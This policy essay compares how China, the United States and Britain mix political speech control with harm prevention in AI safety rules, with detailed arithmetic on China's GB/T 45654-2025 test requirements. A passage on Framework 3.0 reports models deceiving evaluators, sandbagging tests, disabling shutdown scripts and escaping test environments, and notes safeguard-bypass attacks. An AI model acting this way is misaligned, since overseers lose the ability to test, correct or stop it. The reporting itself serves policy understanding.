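# Separating political content control from harm prevention in international AI safety cooperation

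## What do governments mean by "AI safety", and why does it matter for cooperation?

In ordinary English, "AI safety" means preventing AI systems from harming people through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Some governments also use the term for rules on what a chatbot may say about the government, its ideology or its version of history. Under this broader definition, refusing to help someone make a pathogen and refusing to discuss a censored political event both count as safe behavior.

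China offers the clearest example. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists AI risks for developers and officials to manage. One is that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Another is that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security". A second version replaced the framework in September 2025 and says more about weapons and loss of human control. It keeps what *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The second version is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has so far been the main driver of the AI rules that do bind Chinese companies.

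A pathogen made with a model's help in one country can kill people in another, so states that disagree completely about speech still have reasons to work together on the weapons items on the list. Their cooperation depends on whether they can separate those items from the ones about speech.

### Three terms and a test

Political content control means rules that protect a government, its ideology or its official account of events by restricting an AI system's output. Harm prevention means measures that protect users, third parties or the public from injury, crime, accidents or loss of control over AI. A mixed category is an official risk category that covers both.

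Most of the trouble comes from categories that mix harm prevention with political control. One is "information and content safety" in the 2024 framework, where a single sentence covers false information, privacy leaks, and threats to citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security. The category would include a fake evacuation order during a flood and, presumably, an essay disputing the Party's account of a historical event. If a Chinese evaluator tells a foreign colleague that a model passed on content safety, the colleague does not know whether the model blocks the fake order, the essay or both.

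Three questions help to sort a given rule:

1. Whom does it protect?
2. Could someone describe the harm without naming a political view?
3. Can the person affected contest the decision?

Some rules are easy to classify as harm prevention or political control, but most real rules are harder. A rule against giving out synthesis steps for a pathogen protects anyone who might catch the disease, and a biologist can explain the harm without mentioning politics. But nobody can explain a ban on discussing an event without saying which view of it the government rejects.

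Official Chinese doctrine makes it hard to separate political control from harm prevention by asking whom a rule protects. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, describes the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole". On that view, any rule that shields the Party also protects the people, so the rule's stated purpose is not enough to classify it. Classifying it requires identifying who would be hurt, and how, if the model gave the answer the rule forbids.

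Asking for a description free of politics is more useful, provided the question is applied to the actual test items rather than their headings. Almost any government would accept the heading "Promotion of terrorism or extremism". Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, examined sample questions sold as a supplement to China's safety standard and partly written by a body that helped draft it. Colville reports that, in those samples, academic research or a public artwork could count as terrorism and extremism, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture fall under "undermining national unity".

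Whether users can contest a decision is a less reliable test for separating political control from harm prevention. A vaccine researcher whose legitimate question a model refuses often has no appeal either, and nobody would call that refusal political. Having a complaints process doesn't prove much either. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and has been in effect since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), shows that providers must offer a channel for complaints and set a time limit for handling them. Users can use this channel to complain to the company, but not to challenge the rule it is applying. The ability to contest refusals still matters because without it, outsiders have little chance of noticing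 that a harm rule has started to serve a political purpose.

When a rule gets split answers, it is usually a mixed category, and the next step is to look at its parts.

### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In a translator's note to a related draft standard, CSET explains safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Translators from Chinese have to choose between the two words, and they choose differently. The Chinese drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 gave it an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". CSET used "safety" instead because it judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

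That is a reasonable choice for most of the text, but *anquan* has a political use that neither English word conveys. The white paper describes China's approach to national security as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". The Chinese original uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". The government explains that political security means above all keeping the Communist Party in power and preserving the socialist system. It calls political security the "lifeline" of national security, which also covers artificial intelligence. Officials must also stop nonpolitical risks from becoming political ones, which gives them a reason to treat even an ordinary accident or fraud as a possible political problem.

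The same white paper also uses *anquan* for food and drug safety and for safety at work, where it means "safety" in the ordinary English sense, so it would be wrong to conclude that the word is a cover for censorship.

A better translation would not solve the problem either. English distinguishes "safety" from "security" by whether somebody intends the harm, which does not separate harm prevention from political content control. Stopping a terrorist from using a model to build a weapon, for example, is a matter of "security", but it is also harm prevention. CSET found that the concept of *anquan* in the draft standard on labelling training data, mentioned above, covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Party rule. It would still cover all three whether it was translated as "safety" or "security".

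### The bodies that recur

Sheehan and Singer describe the Cyberspace Administration of China as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, the committee behind the framework, is under the agency and writes many of China's technical AI standards. Companies help write these standards. For example, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the drafting organisations for GB/T 45654-2025.

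The China AI Safety and Development Association, by contrast, describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with AI safety institutes abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* It dates from February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to those institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that its founding members include Tsinghua University and Peking University. Its first website was in English only. Its Chinese name translates literally as "AI development and safety research network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name.

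The corresponding body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In Britain it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both countries belong to an international network that ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The aims in its mission statement were to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to minimise harm (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). China is not a member, so the association it presents as its partner for foreign institutes has no seat in the network where those institutes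 regularly meet.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments and use what the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* calls traditional channels (summits, meetings and written documents). Track 2 talks are between private experts, with no officials present. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts.

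Much of the appeal of unofficial formats is that they commit no government to anything. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explain that officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can depart from their talking points and try out an idea without fear that it will become public. Such meetings also keep communication open when official talks break down. Private experts can speak even more freely, since they aren't necessarily expected to defend their government's position. These discussions are worth little unless the results reach policymakers, so USIP's specialists look for a way to report back to ministries, such as a confidential briefing or memo.

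In February 2026, a security research centre at Tsinghua University held separate dialogues in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups was one of the main topics. The report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), covered the same subject (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

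Experts from China may not be able to take part in Track 2 meetings as purely private individuals. Colville argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. If so, Track 2 meetings with them are less free than the format suggests, but they may also be more useful, because what foreigners say there is more likely to reach officials.

### What cooperation could be, and what people fear from it

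States can cooperate on AI safety by sharing tests, warning each other of incidents, writing common standards, signing treaties or simply talking. These activities require very different amounts of agreement about what "safety" means. The international network's first guidance on testing, finished in 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and logging what happened, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two governments could follow all of this guidance and still test for different things. To set a joint pass mark, they would have to agree on what a model must not do. A warning channel requires more agreement than shared testing methods but less than a joint pass mark. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, the White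 House wrote of "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council of "AI", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

One fear is that a joint "safety" label lends approval to censorship. Colville's argument starts with an AI safety pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had read the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville points out that 10 of the 17 signatories also helped develop China's generative AI safety standards, which list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. Colville concludes that when these companies promise safety, they probably mean a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

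The overlap shows that the companies knew the political meaning of the word when they signed, but not that their promises about catastrophic risk are empty, because any company that wants to launch a model in China has to satisfy the regulator whatever else it believes. The two camps are closer on the facts than they sound. Singer, writing with Matt Sheehan ten months after the pledge, expected content control to remain prominent in Chinese regulation, and Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Their real disagreement is about how much weight to give Chinese statements on weapons and loss of control that do not yet have the force of law.

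The evidence is thinner for the opposite fear, that disputes over censorship will block work on dangers both sides face. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the official US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. This is good evidence that such talks drift easily, but it doesn't show that speech rules caused the drift, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not claim that they did. They also regret that the institutes' network left China out, but they do not attribute this to censorship.

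Their remedy is to keep the agenda so narrow that speech never comes up. They want technical officials to exchange methods for a short list of model risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could bring catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its conduct depend on concessions from the other, and the officials would not be seeking a treaty or even shared norms. Most of these risks pass the three questions easily. Unreliable output may not, because GB/T 45654-2025 ties accuracy partly to "mainstream perception", so Chinese and American testers who agreed to measure wrong answers could still disagree about which answers are wrong.

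## How much of China's AI safety rules is political?

China's main safety standard for chatbots and other generative AI lists 31 risks. Three are political, four mix political control with harm prevention, and the other 24 are harms that many other governments would recognise. Although the political and mixed risks make up only seven of the 31, they get almost half of the keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI, which Chinese officials and experts address in separate guidance.

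The standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Whether a model is covered therefore depends on its audience. The standard does not apply to a much more capable model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

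### Sorting the 31 risks

An appendix divides the risks into five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation (7)
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information (2)

Sorting the risks means asking whom each rule protects and whether someone could describe the harm without taking a political view. This takes judgement, and another analyst could reasonably classify two or three risks differently.

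The core-values group contains all three political risks: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. Most countries would punish some of this, such as a call for a violent coup or a leak of military secrets, but the wording covers much more. In the sample test questions that Colville examined for the China Media Project, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China can count as a risk to national security. These rules protect the state, and deciding what harms a "national image" requires a view of how the country ought to look.

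"Promotion of terrorism or extremism" is partly political and partly about preventing harm. A model that helps to plan a bombing endangers anyone nearby, but the sample questions also apply the term to some research and art. A provider (the company offering the service) could test for this risk with questions about bomb plots, artworks or both, and the standard doesn't set the proportions.

The category "false and harmful information" also mixes political control with harm prevention. It would be a sensible limit if an answer had to be both false and harmful, but the standard defines neither word and doesn't specify who decides what is false. A fake cancer cure would count, and a death toll that contradicts the official one presumably could too.

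The broadest mixed risk is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". It covers whatever Chinese law forbids, from fraud to banned political speech, and changes whenever the law does, so a foreign tester could not know what it covered on a given day. An earlier version of the rules, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), at least tied the related term "illegal and unhealthy information" to a regulation listing 20 types of content. The 2025 standard instead defines that term by its own list of risks, which includes this catch-all category.

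The only mixed risk outside the core-values group is gross inaccuracy, which the standard judges partly by "mainstream perception".

The other 24 risks are harms to people or companies. They include ethnic hatred, pornography and violence, which the drafters placed under core values although none of them is mainly about protecting the government. Countries can share these concerns and still set different limits. Many allow adult pornography, for example, while China does not.

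CSET sorts the risks differently, describing a 2024 draft of the standard as mainly a defence against content "the Communist Party finds objectionable". Its examples range from pornography, bullying and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The Party does object to all of these, but for cooperation it matters whether a rule protects private people, as one against defaming them does, or the Party, as a ban on criticising one-party rule does.

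### What the numbers favour

A second appendix turns the list of risks into tests. A provider should keep at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content, at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.

The rules require at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each discrimination risk, but none for the other 14 risks. They also require at least 50 test questions for each risk in those two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. For questions the model should refuse, the rules require at least 20 for each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks and none for the rest.

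Adding up these minimums according to the sorting above gives the following picture.

| | Political | Mixed | Shared | Provider's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 3 | 4 | 24 | – | 31 |
| Keywords | 600 | 600 | 1,300 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Test questions | 150 | 170 | 810 | 870 | 2,000 |
| Questions to refuse | 60 | 60 | 220 | 160 | 500 |

Political and mixed risks make up 23 percent of the list. They account for 48 percent of the keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks, 35 percent of the assigned questions to refuse and 28 percent of the assigned test questions. Providers decide how to use the rest, so the final shares may differ. For example, a cautious company could use all 7,500 unassigned keywords for political risks.

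A risk with only 20 questions has little effect on whether a model passes. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, and each answer counts equally. Suppose a provider builds the smallest permitted bank of 2,000 questions, 20 of them about endangering someone's physical or mental health. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and a draw of 1,000 would contain about 10 of the health questions, usually between 6 and 14. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all 10 would lose about one percentage point. Even if all 20 were drawn, it would lose only two points and would still pass if it did reasonably well on the other questions.

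A model can also fail on a whole group of harms and still pass. The seven risks to other people's rights need only 140 questions in total, so a model that failed every question would lose about seven points.

A model that failed all 150 questions on the three political risks could also pass this test, since they are worth about 7.5 points. It would be much less likely to pass the refusal test, in which testers draw at least 300 of the questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent. In the smallest permitted bank, the political risks account for 60 of 500 questions, so a model that answered all of those would refuse at most about 88 percent and fail. The refusal test need not include any questions about endangering health.

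*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes from similar figures that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". The keyword minimums support that reading. The question minimums support it less well, because they require as many questions on age discrimination as on subverting the state. It would be more exact to say that the tests are strict about forbidden speech, whether political or bigoted, and lenient about harm to individuals.

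Political control also extends to the training data. The provider must check a random sample from each source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, before collecting from it, and must check again after collection. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The label covers 29 of the 31 risks, all except the two about inaccurate and unhelpful answers, so pirated books, pornography and dissident essays all count towards the same 5 percent. A foreign news site could fail just for writing often enough about Chinese politics.

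Providers must then filter whatever they have collected. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96 percent must be clean.

### Questions a model must answer

The standard also limits refusals, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. Nine of the subjects concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. When the model is tested on at least 300 questions drawn from the bank, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

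Part of this is ordinary consumer protection. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning illness or old age would be useless to many people, and developers everywhere try to avoid such excessive caution.

The questions about China also require the model to answer, and to stay within the official account when it does. The standard does not supply correct answers, but an answer about the country's history must not harm the national image or undermine national unity. For example, when Colville asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that no such process exists. A measure of political control that counts only refusals would miss that reply.

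Developers of a model built for one field can leave unrelated subjects out of the questions it must answer, but they then have to add questions on those subjects to the bank it should refuse. The makers of an accounting assistant, for example, could leave out Chinese history, but would then have to show that the assistant declines to discuss it.

### How far companies follow the rules

GB/T 45654-2025 gets most of its force from China's registration system. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which is not legally binding in itself. However, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in July 2023, require companies to register services that can influence public opinion. According to Bit Wise, applicants submit their data labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also get access to the model before release and run their own tests.

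The arithmetic above covers only the minimum that a company must do when it tests itself, and the regulator's official tests may have a quite different balance of questions. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, reports that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often demand better results than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to reach a refusal rate of 97 percent instead of 95. NetEase sells help with compliance and benefits when clients worry about it, so its advice may be overly cautious.

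There are good reasons to doubt that companies follow all of the rules. In its introduction to the final text, CSET questions how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing training data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. Almost all companies run the required tests themselves, although the rules let them hire an outside agency.

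Most of these doubts concern training data and paperwork. An official can hardly inspect billions of documents, but can find out in minutes whether a chatbot will criticise the Party. The political rules on output are therefore probably among the better enforced parts of the standard, and the rules on copyright and consent among the worst enforced. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba urged regulators to rely more on limiting what models produce and to be more relaxed about training data, with exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets.

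Bit Wise also points out that the draft's tests were plain questions and answers. Nobody had to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. The final standard requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs once a service is running, but the scored tests still use questions from a bank. Such questions are a weak test of whether a determined person could get help with a weapon.

### Frontier risks in separate documents

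Chinese safety rules for generative AI once mentioned frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models. One sentence in TC260's February 2024 document required providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence had little practical effect. It was in chapter 4 of the document, and companies had to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8. It had no test questions, keywords or pass mark.

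The February document's passage on catastrophic risk is missing from the two standards agencies' May 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), and from the final standard. The drafters also cut some political clauses, which had banned training on material that China blocks online and told companies to steer their models towards "positive" content. The missing passage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials chose censorship over catastrophic risk. The drafters may just have been removing passages that were hard to test.

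The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework soon returned to frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning in version 2.0 that extremists and terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that look up information while answering. The framework recommends keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. To guard against loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

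Some of the advice is thin. Version 2.0 includes a warning that criminals could use open models, which anyone can download and alter, to train malicious ones. The proposed countermeasure is for developers to do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it is hard to see how a company could tell whether it had complied.

The framework can still lead to firmer rules. It includes a scheme for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this scheme into a formal standard. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety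 Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted in 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to issue further binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and was using the yearly frameworks to keep its influence.

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than either earlier version on loss of control. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or manage. TC260 wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, although it also calls innovation and development the first priority.

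The model risks listed in version 3.0 would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. Models may deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or acquire system permissions without authorisation. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of test environments into outside systems. Version 3.0 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable, which is a problem for any government that wants to rely on another's results.

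Other parts would be harder to share. Version 3.0 lists the risk that attackers will bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce "illegal information", a label that in China covers political speech as well as dangerous instructions. By that definition, getting a model to write a banned essay is the same kind of failure as getting it to write a recipe for nerve gas. The section on supply chains accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to block the world's AI supply, which American officials are unlikely to accept as a safety risk.

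China was still developing its plans for binding rules in late 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported in September that the government was turning its principles into concrete rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) so that users keep the power to decide. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, described plans for legislation and a broad set of standards, partly in response to fears that AI could escape human control. The reports gave no timetable.

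*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another project, a state-led set of tests for more ordinary failures such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Data leaks are promising for shared testing because a tester can plant a secret in a system and see whether the model reveals it. Tests for hallucinations are just as easy to share when the questions are about chemistry, but not when they are about a disputed border.

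### Does China already keep the two apart?

On paper, China has partly separated harm prevention from political content control. A company registering a chatbot works mainly from the standard GB/T 45654-2025, which lists political risks first and does not include frontier risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons and loss of control. A foreign institute could adopt those parts of the framework without accepting anything in the standard about core socialist values.

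But the separation has left frontier risks with the weaker document. Political risks are covered by keywords, test questions and pass marks, and a regulator checks compliance. A company may add questions on pathogens to its test bank, perhaps under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require any. A foreign government can therefore learn almost nothing from a model's pass under GB/T 45654-2025 about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

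The same institutions also write both kinds of document. TC260 is responsible for the standard and the frameworks. China's national computer emergency response centre led the work on version 2.0 and helped draft the standard. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who welcomed version 2.0's attention to extreme risks, is listed as a main drafter of the February 2024 document. This overlap need not prevent separation, since one committee can write two standards. It may help, because the people who know how to turn a list of risks into a pass-or-fail test already work on frontier risks.

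A harder obstacle is that some Chinese experts explain frontier risks in political terms. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that version 2.0 guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily (2025). One of the three political risks in GB/T 45654-2025 also includes "social stability". Sheehan and Singer argue that if AI escaped human control, it would escape the Party's control too. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, which makes its concern more believable. But Chinese and foreign officials could agree that humans must stay in control while disagreeing about which humans should have that control.

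A Chinese standard on weapons and cyberattacks, with its own questions and pass mark and no reference to core values, would be much better evidence of separation. Foreign experts would also need access to the text, and TC260's recent record on this is discouraging. GB/T 45654-2025 was issued in April 2025, but TC260 didn't put the text online until two months later. Two companion standards, on data labelling and training data, were also completed that April, but in December 2025 CSET still could not find the full final text of either.

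## Do other governments put political aims into AI safety rules?

Other governments, including some democracies, put political aims into their rules for AI. The United States reserves the right to test the models it buys for "unsolicited ideological content". The European Union tells large platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse". A Turkish court has blocked a chatbot's insults against the president. Britain has instead removed speech from the work of its AI institute.

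These rules look much less alike when judged by the three questions used for China: whom does the rule protect, can the harm be described without referring to politics, and can anyone contest the decision?

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that limits which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

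The order most directly protects the officials who use these models, and it does not shield the president from criticism. For example, an official could ask a model for the best arguments against the order, and the answer would break neither principle.

Describing the harm without taking a political view is harder. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. People of any politics can call that inaccurate. But the order's definition of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many social scientists study both as facts, and treating any use of them as a distortion requires a political view. Ideological neutrality is therefore a mixed category by the definitions used here.

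The order allows developers to build in a partisan judgment if a user asks for it or can readily see that it is there. They can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Chinese providers lack this option, because labelling a banned opinion would not allow them to keep it in a chatbot.

A company that breaks its contract gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. The order creates no new right to sue the government, although a company could presumably dispute a termination as under any other federal contract.

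In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued instructions for carrying out the order. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeat the neutrality principle but leave out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask what the safety filters block, how the model scored on tests of political bias, and whether the developer changed it to comply with another government's rules. The last item would cover both a Chinese model trained to respect core socialist values and an American model adjusted for European law. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends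 them.

Two agencies then wrote contract terms. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drew serious objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) ("Trump government fights 'woke AI' bias, tech industry doubts rules are workable"), the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, objected that language models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones. The alliance wanted contractors to be required only to make commercially reasonable efforts.

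GSA conceded much of this in its final clause, which mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. But the government may still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

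A day later the Pentagon restored the original wording. Its contract templates are meant to enforce both principles, and in the covering memo it calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Defenders of the order can point to evidence that chatbots lean left. 商傳媒 cites a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 percent of the time, presented both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave the right-leaning side alone. A government has a fair interest in not buying slanted advice. But the order's neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and the analysis doesn't show that they intended the slant.

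Critics object to the order for different reasons. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls its implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Hickok (2026) argues in Lawfare that OMB's instructions are too weak because they do little about existing contracts and let vendors evaluate themselves.

Another worry is that the government could call any company that displeases it "woke". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, 商傳媒 reports. Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat. The dispute was about military use and had little to do with what the models said about race or sex. But it shows how much pressure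 a government can apply as a large customer, without passing any law on speech.

### What Washington asks its testers to do

The order applies only to purchases, but the AI Action Plan, which the White House published the same day, gives instructions to NIST and its AI centre, CAISI. The plan's text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce risks.

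The plan's stated reason is that government policy should not interfere with free speech. This reason has some merit, because officials who warn against misinformation have to decide what is true. But "misinformation", like China's "false and harmful information", covers both dangerous hoaxes and political disputes, so deleting the word removes both from the guide.

In this case the deletion may change little. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, but NIST's July 2024 companion guide to generative AI does cover it, under "information integrity". More than a year after the plan came out, the notice above NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* still described the revision as in progress.

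The plan also directs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points". The results would be useful to people who use those models, since they may not know that an answer follows an official line. But the testing requires CAISI to decide which statements are inaccurate or misleading. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows that CAISI's first report on the Chinese company DeepSeek included a count of Party narratives alongside tests of whether attackers could hijack the models. A Chinese institute could use the same format to count American talking points.

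American officials want references to misinformation removed from the guide for American companies, but they want misinformation from foreign governments measured. One can defend both positions by arguing that a state's propaganda is worse than a citizen's mistake. A Chinese negotiator is unlikely to accept that measuring foreign governments' misinformation is free of politics.

### Britain takes speech out of its institute

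Britain made the clearest attempt to separate political content control from harm prevention. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also asked it to consider risks from the models themselves.

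Every item on that list easily passes the first two questions, because the victims are people and we can describe what happens to them without taking a view on British politics.

The exclusion matters more than the new name, since "security" can be as political a word as "safety". A public statement of what the British institute will not work on separates it from speech policy, as does the decision to assign that work elsewhere. Kyle gave work on bias and discrimination to other parts of the department, including a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

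The government narrowed the institute's remit but was reluctant to admit it. The institute had earlier given part of its attention to misinformation and bias, as Meyer (2025) recalled in Fortune. Yet in his statement to Parliament, published in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described the security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same.

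The narrower remit drew criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and other experts saw a move from safety to national security. They have a point. If a system for screening benefit claims wrongly rejects disabled applicants, it harms private people in a way that is easy to describe. Preventing that is harm prevention, yet it was removed from the government institute's remit along with free speech. The British position is easy for foreign partners to understand partly because it leaves out some real harms as well as the political disputes.

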